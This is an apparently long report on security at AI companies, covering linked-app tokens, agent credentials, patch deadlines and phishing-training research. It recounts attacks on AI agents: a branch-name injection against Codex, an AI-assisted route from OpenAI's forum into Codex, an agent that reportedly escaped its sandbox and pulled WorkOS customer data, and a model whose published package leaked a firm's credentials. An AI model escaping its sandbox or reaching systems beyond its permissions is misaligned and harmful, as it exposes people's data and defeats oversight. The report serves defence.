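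The security key protects only the moment when an employee agrees to link an app. After that, the app uses a token. Some tokens last an hour and others last until somebody cancels them, but an app with a short-lived token usually also has a refresh token that it can use to get a new one. The app often keeps its access after the employee changes their password. A stolen browser session starts on a laptop that the company may manage, but a linked app's token is stored on the vendor's servers, where the company can't install updates or look for malware.

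A developer creates an API key on a settings page and pastes it into a program, and anyone who has the key can use it. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) describes a breach at OpenCode, a coding tool, that may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users. Securing their own logins would not have protected those users, because OpenCode had copies of their keys. Sharing keys increases the risk. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model partly through shared accounts and API keys at a contractor, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

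Stolen tokens also leave less time to react than stolen password hashes, because a live token works at once, while a thief still has to guess the password behind each hash. *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an attack in November on the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis exposed all its users' password hashes and live tokens, and that the company shut down key services.

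### Agents that act as the employee

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step itself. It needs access to be useful, and the easiest access to give it is the employee's own. OpenAI said in December 2025 that more than 92% of its technical staff used its agent Codex, and that Codex reviewed every internal pull request (a proposed change to code). At that scale, agents handle much of the company's code every day with permissions that people granted earlier.

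Codex runs each task in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, which copies the code from GitHub using a short-lived token. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that the security company BeyondTrust had found a flaw in how Codex handled the names of code branches. An attacker could use a specially written name to run commands inside the container and take the token without using the engineer's login. SecurityWeek quotes BeyondTrust's conclusion that coding agents are "live execution environments with access to sensitive credentials" and that companies need to check any text the agents take in as strictly as input to any other application.

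### Hacktron and OpenAI's internal code

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron got from a public help forum to OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours. Their paper *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes the sequence almost hour by hour.

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, whose maker also hosts the site. Discourse relied on an image library with a flaw that let an attacker take over the server by uploading a specially made picture. The researchers found the flaw on 23 July with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but couldn't get that model to build a reliable attack. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they used it to build a working attack overnight (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*). They controlled the forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July.

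Access to the forum should not have given the researchers access to anything else. People log in to it with their OpenAI accounts, and in a sound single sign-on system the identity provider confirms the user's identity to the forum without giving it any credentials that work elsewhere. A mistake in OpenAI's configuration let the researchers get from the forum into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there. Several of these accounts belonged to OpenAI employees, one of whom had linked Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request in the company's main internal repository. They stopped testing at about 15:30.

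Because rootxharsh and colleagues deliberately avoided looking at sensitive material, nobody can say exactly how much they could have read. They think the same route could have given access to the Slack and email of anyone who had linked those services. The chain they list ends at internal repositories and doesn't include model weights.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own side about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500, which it says covers only that flaw. It disputes their right to attack the forum, which its bounty program (a standing offer to pay for reported flaws) explicitly excluded. OpenAI has a point, since it can't freely invite people to break into another company's servers. But a real attacker would have ignored the exclusion and would not have reported anything. Even with a prompt report, OpenAI confirmed a fix nearly 17 hours after the researchers took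 over the forum.

*Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) describes the case as a failure of patching and identity that any competent security program should have prevented. That seems right about identity but only half right about patching. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but they hadn't marked the change as a security fix, and the version of Debian Linux that the forum ran on still lacked it. An ordinary check for missing updates would probably have found nothing to install, and Discourse was responsible for updating the server anyway.

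Password managers and security keys were irrelevant because the researchers exploited the trust between two services and didn't need to impersonate the employee at a login page. A rule that staff accounts work only from managed devices might have stopped them if OpenAI had applied it to Codex. Separate accounts for the forum might also have stopped them, since employees don't need to answer public questions from an account that can also reach the company's source code.

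### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. On 26 October the Washington Post reported on a draft in which Cathedral described getting into Anthropic's internal systems under Anthropic's bounty program. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises both companies' versions. Cathedral's AI agents exploited flaws in business software from an outside supplier and took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages.

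Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they didn't reach Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break Anthropic's own software. Cathedral then broke into a supplier's product within hours.

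Cathedral wrote of a severe mismatch between new attack capabilities and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting, describes the dispute.

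Both companies have something to gain. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and has contracts with three federal agencies, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic would naturally prefer the word "limited". Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation and said the researchers had found a serious problem. He added that third-party applications linked to company systems are a problem everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view deserves more weight than either company's, although he had read Cathedral's report, not Anthropic's logs.

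Even on Anthropic's account, the loss could have helped a competitor, because the Slack messages included discussion of advanced models. A strict staff login protects those messages from someone posing as an employee, but not from a flaw in another program that can read them.

Monitoring did help. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's systems flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It switched the software off until the supplier confirmed a fix. That was sensible, but a company can do it quickly only if it knows which products are connected to what.

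An Anthropic employee who had resigned publicly the month before had criticised the company for, among other things, relying on conventional commercial software. But it's hard to see an alternative, because fewer people would have been looking for flaws in a payroll system that Anthropic wrote for itself.

### WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev

More disclosures came within days. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes three of them alongside two trends. Hackers use AI tools to speed up attacks, and they steal access tokens for AI services to run models at someone else's expense. Northflank and Trigger.dev run other companies' software, and such services commonly store their customers' keys. A stolen staff token at an AI company could be worth more than free computing if it also worked on unreleased models.

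WorkOS provides login systems, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported unauthorised access to an internal tool used by its sales and customer-facing staff. The intruder got names, addresses, phone numbers and fragments of correspondence. The incident doesn't appear to have been a token theft. Four days later, in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS identified the intruder as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment.

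The agent first reached the tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October, when WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database. WorkOS then removed public access to the tool, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). A baseline control might well have been enough here, since WorkOS sells staff logins and could have put a tool that only staff need behind one.

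A company's own AI tools need the same protection. An intruder who took over an in-house agent would get whatever access the company had given it, which could be far more than a sales tool has.

### Limiting what programs can do

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company is investing both in AI-assisted defence and in "doing the basics correctly". For delegated access, the basics start with an inventory. Administrators can usually list the apps that staff have linked to the company's email, chat and code services, and see each app's permissions. They can remove unused links and require approval for new ones. If each linked supplier had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, a company with 40 of them would have a 55% chance of at least one, and a company with 10 would have an 18% chance. The 2% is invented and breaches often cluster, but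 removing unused links clearly helps and takes little effort. The inventory will miss API keys pasted into files, so the company also has to scan its code and documents for them.

The next step is to limit each token's permissions and lifetime. A thief can do much less with a token that can read one project for an hour than with one that can change everything the employee can. Short lifetimes help less when an attacker can repeat the theft. The token exposed by the flaw BeyondTrust found was already short-lived, but someone who could exploit the flaw again could have taken a new one. Limiting a token to one repository would also help little at OpenAI, which keeps much of its code in a monorepo, a single large repository shared by many projects. Removing write permission would at least have blocked Hacktron's pull request.

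Agents should also have their own identities. When an agent uses an employee's token, its actions appear in the logs as the employee's, and nobody can shut it off without disrupting that person's work. With a separate account, the company can give the agent fewer permissions than its user, notice when it does something unusual and disable it in seconds. This wouldn't have kept Hacktron out by itself, because the researchers gave orders through the employee's own Codex account, and a separately identified agent would still have carried them out. But it would have limited the researchers to the agent's permissions instead of the employee's.

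The security firm Sophos advises companies to assume that an agent can reach everything it can touch, including suppliers, but an agent may also affect systems beyond those. The law firm Lowenstein describes an incident from Anthropic's evaluations in which a model placed a software package in a public registry, and 15 systems that the model had no information about downloaded it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically ran the package, which then sent out the company's credentials. An inventory of the agent's permissions would not have included those systems. For the simpler case, where an agent logs in to systems it shouldn't, Lowenstein advises companies to know what agents can reach, control their credentials and monitor outgoing traffic. Such monitoring could also have helped the security company.

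There is reason to do this soon because, according to Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), AI is rapidly reducing the time, money and skill needed to find and exploit software flaws. Hacktron's overnight success with a newer model is a small example. A company can decide in advance how much each supplier's product can read, even though it can't know which one will fail next.

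### What a key touch proves when an agent does the work

Some actions are serious enough that a person should confirm them, and touching a security key seems a natural way to do it. A valid signature proves that someone just touched a registered key in response to a request from the genuine site, but not that they understood the request. If the key also checked a PIN or fingerprint, that person was very probably its owner.

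The server can tie a challenge to one action, such as adding a particular change to the company's code, so that nobody can use the same signature to approve a different action. But most keys have no screen, so the employee relies on what the computer displays. If the agent writes the summary shown there, the employee is approving the agent's description of its own work. The confirmation page should come from the service that will carry out the action and show the actual files, recipients or permissions.

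The protection also depends on where the agent runs. An agent on a remote server cannot touch a key on an engineer's desk, so the touch requirement is a real barrier. An agent on the engineer's own laptop, like malware there, may be able to time its request so that the engineer approves it with a touch meant for something else.

As with logins, asking staff to touch a security key too often defeats the purpose. In one job that OpenAI described, Codex worked for seven hours and took more than 200 turns to produce a change of roughly 500 lines. Requiring a touch at every turn would mean one about every two minutes, and few people would keep reading the requests. A single touch at the start proves that someone began the job, but it does not verify what the agent does in the sixth hour, by which time it may have read instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or a bug report.

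A better arrangement is to let the agent work freely on a copy of the code, using a token with limited permissions, and to require a security-key touch before its work has effects outside that copy: when code goes into live systems, data leaves the company, or the agent requests a new credential or wider permissions. In November, 1Password (2026) disclosed that an attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to push malicious code to backend services, which then downloaded customers' names and email addresses. The attacker didn't reach customers' vaults. If those services had accepted new code only after a touch, an attacker who had only the account could not have deployed the malicious code.

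Requiring a touch on a security key is much less useful against copying. An agent has to read code and documents constantly to do its job, so a company can't ask for a touch each time, and a thief who controls the agent can read them too. If research would lose its value once a competitor saw it, the company has to keep it out of the agent's reach.

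## Monitoring that devices are up to date

Malware on an employee's computer can use a session that the employee opened with a security key, and one missing update can be enough to let the malware in. Suppose a researcher logs in from a company laptop whose browser lacks the latest security update, then opens a web page that exploits the unpatched flaw and installs malware. The attacker now has access through the researcher's session, even though every login control worked.

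The main defence is to install updates (patches) before attackers use the security flaws (vulnerabilities) that they fix. A flaw that attackers are already using when its patch comes out is called a zero-day. Attackers often need two flaws, one to run code on the machine and another to gain full control of it. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that 535 of the 1,093 flaws Microsoft fixed in November were of the second kind. An intruder with full control may be able to switch off the machine's security software.

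### How the loop works

A company can simply ask staff to install updates, but it then has no idea who has done so. Monitoring works as a loop:

1. The company keeps an inventory of every laptop, phone and server that can reach its data, with a named owner for each.
2. A management program on each device regularly sends in the versions of the operating system, browser and other software.
3. The company's server compares these with the current versions and counts the days since each missing update came out.
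4. As the deadline approaches, the employee gets warnings, and the program may offer to install the update overnight.
5. After the deadline, the identity provider refuses logins from the device and ends its open sessions. The device can still reach the update server.
6. The employee installs the update and restarts. The program sends in the new versions, and access returns without a call to the help desk.

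Security teams call the comparison a posture check. It can also cover other settings, such as whether the disk is encrypted.

A device that stops reporting has to count as out of date, because otherwise a device with a broken management program would be exempt from the rule. An update that is waiting for a restart doesn't yet protect the device. A check on the operating system alone would miss the media software that attackers used to get into the LastPass engineer's computer. That computer was the engineer's own, so it might not have been in the inventory at all. Some companies, including Anthropic, also let only approved software run, which leaves fewer programs to keep up to date.

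The check also has to account for when a product's support ends. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027. If the updates stop then, a Windows 10 laptop could have every available update installed and still become less secure each month.

The biggest weakness is that each device reports its own status. Malware with full control of a laptop may be able to report false version numbers. A posture check is therefore good for finding poorly maintained machines before an attack, but it is weak evidence that a machine is free of malware afterward.

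### RAND's deadlines

RAND sets update deadlines at each of its lower security levels. The figures for SL2 and SL3 are examples.

| Level | Computers that staff use | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | Two weeks, or a month where updating is very difficult or risky |
| SL2 | 7 days, or the device loses access | 21 days, or the system loses access |
| SL3 | 2 days for critical updates, or the device loses access | 7 days for critical updates, or the system loses access |

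In the first column, RAND's SL2 and SL3 rules refer to "personal devices", which in context seems to mean the computers that individual people work on, rather than the production systems that run the company's services. The rules also cover firmware, the software built into hardware, which people tend to forget because it rarely draws their attention.

The loss of access matters more than the exact number of days. Suppose a company has 3,000 laptops and half of them install a new update within 5 days. If each laptop that is still waiting has the same chance of updating on any given day, the number unpatched after t days is

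unpatched(t) = 3,000 × 2^(−t/5)

By this formula, about 1,140 laptops still lack the update at day 7 and 430 at day 14, and an attacker needs only one of them. If the company refuses access at day 7, none of the 1,140 can reach its data until their owners update. Real fleets probably have more long-overdue laptops than the formula predicts, because some people put off every update and some laptops sit in drawers for months. The deadline blocks these laptops too.

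But most of the risk comes before the deadline. Without a deadline, the 3,000 laptops would spend about 21,600 laptop-days with access but without the patch. The 7-day rule cuts that to about 13,400, or by 38%. A 2-day rule would cut it by 76%, but if nobody changed their habits, it would also lock out about 2,270 people on the third morning. A company that wants a deadline that short has to speed up installation first, for example by updating laptops overnight.

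### How soon attackers use a flaw

Companies used to have more time to install a patch before attackers exploited the vulnerability it fixed. Google's threat researchers put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch was released.

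Patching can still prevent attacks, because an average of −7 days is compatible with most attacks starting after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch, a second flaw 3 days after and a third 6 days after, the average is −7 days. A company that patches within two days then avoids two of the three attacks, while one that takes the full seven days may avoid none.

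Quick patching also helps with zero-days, because more attackers exploit a flaw once it is public. Help Net Security describes flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patches came out in late July 2025, and three more afterwards.

The security company Rapid7 measured how long newly published flaws took to reach the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. So at least half of the flaws that reached the list did so within 5 days, when half of the laptops in the example would still be unpatched. Exploitation may start well before CISA lists a flaw, so companies probably have even less time to patch.

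AI is likely to shorten it further. Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the software before and after the update, and Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to automate this comparison. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, and that the rise came mainly from the rapid use of flaws that already had patches. This is fairly good news for defenders, because timely updates would have stopped those attacks.

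### Slow patching and breaches

Companies are taking longer to patch their software, even as attackers move faster. The 2026 edition of the annual data breach study by Verizon, the American telecoms company, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in, for the first time in the study's 19 years. The average time to patch rose by almost two weeks, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). That increase alone is nearly as long as RAND's SL1 rule allows for patching. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to companies falling behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI, although they expect new AI models to make the problem worse.

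These findings support patching in general more than they support monitoring laptops. None of the figures gives the share of breaches that began on an employee's out-of-date computer, and many exploited flaws are in machines exposed directly to the internet. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes espionage groups that target routers and VPN devices (which connect remote staff to the office network) because these usually lack the security software that a laptop has. An AI company should include its network equipment in the same inventory and probably give it the shortest patching deadline.

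### The flood of patches in 2026

AI is also finding flaws faster than people have ever had to fix them. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another tracker's count. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that, in VulnCheck's figures, the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. If that rate holds for this year's flaws, attackers will exploit about 1,400 of them, roughly twice as many as last year. Google's count is far lower, presumably because it uses a stricter definition, but it is rising too.

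Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, up from a monthly average of about 100 a year earlier. Only one of the October flaws was known to be under attack at the time. Microsoft also fixed 974 flaws in September, according to *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (Krebs, 2026), and 1,093 in November. Attackers were already exploiting four of the roughly 3,500 flaws fixed over the three months.

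Because so few flaws are exploited, many experts recommend choosing which to fix first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues for ranking them by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact instead of by severity score alone. In October, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra similarly suggested starting with the Microsoft flaws that had entered CISA's catalog that year, of which there were only 26.

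This advice is sensible for servers, where each update may need its own testing and downtime, but it matters less for laptops. Microsoft bundles a month's Windows fixes into one update, so an employee restarts once whether the bundle fixes 100 flaws or 1,400. The company only has to decide how quickly to push out the bundle, and is right to hurry if even one of the flaws it fixes is being exploited.

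### Whether seven days is still short enough

The US government has already shortened its deadlines for fixing the worst flaws. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to patch according to risk. The deadlines depend on four factors: whether the device is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. These factors produce 16 combinations, which matches the 16 tiers that the security company Tenable describes. Agencies have three calendar days to fix flaws in the most dangerous combinations. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that they have two weeks for many others and up to two months for the least serious category. Some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's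 *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

An AI company should be careful about copying the first question, about exposure. Outsiders usually can't connect to a laptop on a home network, so the laptop would count as unexposed and get extra time for updates. But its browser and email program regularly open material written by attackers, so a flaw in either should be treated the way CISA treats a flaw in a public server.

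Seven days therefore still seems reasonable as the maximum for ordinary updates on staff laptops, but it is too long for flaws that attackers are already using. RAND's SL3 figure of two days is a better rule for those, and a company can adopt it without meeting the rest of SL3. The company could apply the two-day deadline whenever a flaw in software on its laptops enters CISA's catalog or the vendor reports attacks. Based on the figures for September to November, flaws in Microsoft's products would have triggered that deadline at least once a month, which staff can tolerate.

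Patch deadlines don't protect against flaws that have no patch yet, and an update doesn't remove malware already on the device. In the most serious cases, CISA requires agencies to check whether an intruder got into the system before it was patched. The same check makes sense for a laptop that was missing the fix for an exploited flaw, especially if its user can access model weights. Otherwise, a laptop that an attacker controls could pass the posture check after the update and regain access.

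### Updates that break things

Installing updates quickly can cause harm when an update is faulty. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. For this reason, security teams often test updates before releasing them, and Krebs reports that the size of Microsoft's recent batches of updates is straining these teams further.

Releasing an update in stages can catch faults before they reach every laptop, with little delay. A company with 3,000 laptops could send the update to 30 of them on the first day, 300 more on the second and the rest on the third. If a fault affects one laptop in 20, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the first 30 fails (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it affects one in 100, the chance is 26% on the first day and rises to 96% by the end of the second. The early groups should include researchers as well as office staff, because they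 use different software. For a flaw under active attack, the company can run through the stages in hours and accept more crashed laptops, since each crash loses a day's work but the theft of a research plan can't be undone.

### Updates that carry malware

Installing updates promptly also carries a risk, because attackers can deliver malware through the update itself. RAND cites the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers used one software supplier to reach its customers, including Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon. Customers who updated promptly got the malicious version first. For operating systems and browsers, however, known flaws are a much more frequent danger than malicious updates, so prompt installation is usually safer.

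The balance is different for developer packages, the ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. Almost anyone can publish a package, and installing one can bring in dozens of others. In 2024, PyPI briefly stopped accepting new accounts and projects after attackers flooded it with malicious packages whose names resembled those of popular ones. An engineer who installs such a package may run the attacker's code on a machine that holds access tokens for the company's source code.

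A company can set its tools to ignore any package version less than, say, a week old. This works if someone else finds the malicious version during that week. The registry noticed the 2024 flood as it happened, so a short delay would probably have protected a company from most of it. But a week's delay would not have helped in 2018, when malicious code spread through a popular npm package for nearly two months before anyone noticed. By then, people had downloaded it 8 million times.

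Delaying updates is also risky, because old packages can contain known flaws. RAND cites a finding that 48% of open-source codebases contain at least one known high-risk flaw, and that 11% of Java codebases were still open to Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in a widely used logging package, long after it was patched. The sensible compromise is to delay routine releases but allow security fixes through immediately. The company should check a claimed fix against a public vulnerability database, because an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent security fix.

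### Personal phones

Phones carry work email and chat, so they need patches as much as laptops do. In November, Apple issued updates outside its normal schedule for at least nine flaws, one of which reportedly let a remote attacker join an iMessage group chat and receive its messages. But many employees use their own phones for work, and they reasonably object to software that lets an employer see their apps or erase their photos.

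RAND's SL3 rule bars any device that doesn't meet the company's security policies from joining its network. Personal phones must either stay off the network or meet similar rules. At SL2, RAND also bans personal use of work devices, which limits what staff put on them.

A company has three practical choices for staff phones. It can issue work phones, which is the cleanest option and costs little next to a researcher's salary. It can let staff create a separate work area on their own phones, which lets the company see the operating system version and control the work apps but not look at the rest. Or it can keep work data off personal phones, which is easier once employees log in with hardware keys and no longer need their phones for codes. The second option is a fair compromise for most staff, as long as the company publishes exactly what it can see. Anyone with access to model weights should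 have a work phone, because malware that takes over a whole personal phone can also reach the work area.

### Researchers' machines

Researchers have some of the best reasons to refuse updates. A training run may last for weeks and fail if the machine restarts. An experiment may depend on a particular version of a graphics driver, and some people run versions of Linux that the company's device management software doesn't support. If an update rule makes their work impossible, they will get around it or persuade a manager to exempt the whole team, which would leave the people with the most valuable access on the least protected computers.

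It helps to run experiments on a separate machine from the one used to sign in to accounts. A researcher can use an ordinary managed laptop, which follows the 7-day rule without exception, for email, chat and web browsing, and connect from it to the experiment machine. The experiment machine follows the 21-day rule for production systems, has no email or general web browsing, and can reach only the data the experiment needs. Long runs can save their progress regularly, as most large ones already do in case hardware fails, so that a restart loses hours of work rather than weeks.

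Some machines will still miss the deadline. The company can grant each one an exception with an owner, a reason and an end date, and cut the machine's access to other systems in the meantime. A list of twenty exceptions that expire within a month is manageable. If half a research team's machines are on the list, the company should fix the update process instead of renewing the exceptions.

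## Mandatory security training and phishing drills

Most of the controls described so far still need staff to do something, such as keep a spare key, refuse a login code that arrives in a message or restart a laptop before a deadline. Companies use training to teach these habits and to make staff better at spotting phishing. The evidence that training improves phishing detection is much weaker than the size of the training industry suggests.

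Training takes four common forms. New employees get onboarding lessons, usually on the company's rules and how to set up their accounts. Annual courses repeat general advice to all staff, mostly through online videos and quizzes. In a phishing simulation, the security team sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the trick. Researchers call this instant lesson embedded training. Role-specific training covers the requests that a particular job attracts, such as account resets for help desk agents or data exports for engineers who can access the model weights.

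RAND requires basic onboarding training at SL1. SL2 adds periodic mandatory training for all employees and active drills. A company could probably meet these requirements with a standard package of videos and simulated phishing emails. Researchers have tested such packages on tens of thousands of employees.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The exercise had ten campaigns, each with a different email, and more than 19,500 employees each received one email a month.

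The centre randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. Those who clicked in the other four groups got either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise, with content that was either general or tailored to the email they had just clicked.

Click rates were 1.7 percentage points lower on average in the groups with lessons, which made people in these groups 9.5% less likely to click. The difference is statistically significant, but the choice of email affected click rates far more, as the rates for five of the ten emails show.

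| Subject of the email | Control group | Groups with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The lessons cut clicks on the email about a login account by about two thirds, but made no consistent difference to clicks on the one about an Outlook password, so it is hard to argue that they taught people to recognise fake login requests in general.

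Lowering the click rate by 1.7 percentage points does little to keep an attacker out. If an attacker emails 20 untrained researchers, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If training lowers each person's rate to 8.3%, the chance is still 82%.

Embedded training also doesn't reach most staff, because only people who click get the lesson. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven simulated emails and then clicked on the eighth.

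The medical centre also requires an annual online course with a heavy emphasis on phishing. Employees take it at different times of year, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished it with people who had taken it long before or were overdue. They found no significant link between how recently someone had taken the course and how likely they were to click. The estimated odds of clicking fell slightly, by 0.2% for each extra month since the course, which is the opposite of what would be expected if the training helped.

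This comparison would not reveal a permanent benefit, because the centre had no group of staff exempt from the course. But earlier studies found that people lose what they learn from such training within one to five months, so a permanent benefit seems unlikely.

### How long people spend on the lessons

The simplest explanation for the small gain is that few staff read the lessons through. More than half the sessions at San Diego ended within 10 seconds, and over three quarters lasted less than a minute. Staff completed only 24% of sessions. Repetition doesn't seem to be the cause, since staff completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones.

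People who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email than people who had received an exercise but not finished one. Interactive training would be worth having if everyone could get that benefit.

The random assignment doesn't settle this question, because employees chose whether to finish the exercises they received, and those who finished may be more careful with email anyway. Ho and colleagues point out that if finishing were just a sign of carefulness, people who finished a static lesson would also have done better than those who didn't, but they didn't do better. This is some evidence for a real effect, but exercises take more effort to finish than static lessons. An exercise requires an answer to every question, while a static page only requires clicking a button at the bottom. Staff completed 33% of the general static pages and only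 16% of the general exercises, so those who finished exercises may have been a more careful group.

Selection may also explain a result in the opposite direction, that each additional static lesson someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking again. Only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons. Ho and colleagues adjusted for earlier failures, but they couldn't rule out other differences between these people and their coworkers.

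### Three studies at other companies

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), from ETH Zurich, found that lessons could make employees more likely to fall for phishing. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a voluntary lesson whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake site. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 taken by the half who saw no lesson.

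A questionnaire gave a possible reason. Of the respondents who remembered seeing the lesson, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is only a plausible guess at the cause.

Warnings displayed above the emails worked much better. Participants who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, while an equally large group that saw short warnings took 998. Longer warnings that gave reasons showed no statistically significant improvement over short ones. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, because the company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, and some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

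The ETH group then tried to separate the effect of a lesson's content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some participants who failed a test by entering details on the fake site got a lesson. Others got only an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group was not told about its failures.

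Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who got the lesson (about one person) and 1.5% of those who got the warning (about two). These counts are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. But the warning worked about as well as the lesson despite containing no advice on spotting phishing, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the reminder.

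In interviews with 25 participants, almost all of those who had repeatedly fallen for the phishing drills remembered the lesson page, but almost none had read it. One participant could recite the usual rules for spotting phishing but had fallen for all three drill emails. Sending the lesson the next morning worked as well as showing it immediately. Promising a box of chocolates for a correct report did not produce more reports, and compulsory lessons for people who had failed twice made no significant difference.

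Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that compulsory training did not significantly change how often staff at an American financial technology firm clicked on or reported a simulated phishing email. They randomly assigned 12,511 participants to a video course, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Each participant then received one simulated email within three months. Of the trained staff, 10.5% clicked and 9.7% reported the email, compared with 9.8% and 8.9% of untrained staff.

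The title slightly overstates the findings. For compliance reasons, the firm could leave only 462 people untrained, so the difference in click rates has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a gain as small as the one at San Diego. Training also seemed to help more with the most convincing emails than with easy ones, by 9 to 10 points. That would matter to an AI company, whose staff can expect convincing emails, but if the firm spread its emails evenly, fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard one. This effect is worth testing again with a larger control group.

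### Why other studies find a benefit

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more encouraging results from 12 months of continuous phishing drills with immediate feedback. The share of staff who fell for the emails dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last three months.

However, a fall in click rates over time is hard to interpret when the emails differ so much. At San Diego, a manager could have made the click rate appear to fall from 31% to under 2% by sending the vacation email first and the Outlook email later. The 2025 study used randomly assigned groups and adjusted for the month, but acknowledges that this didn't remove every such effect.

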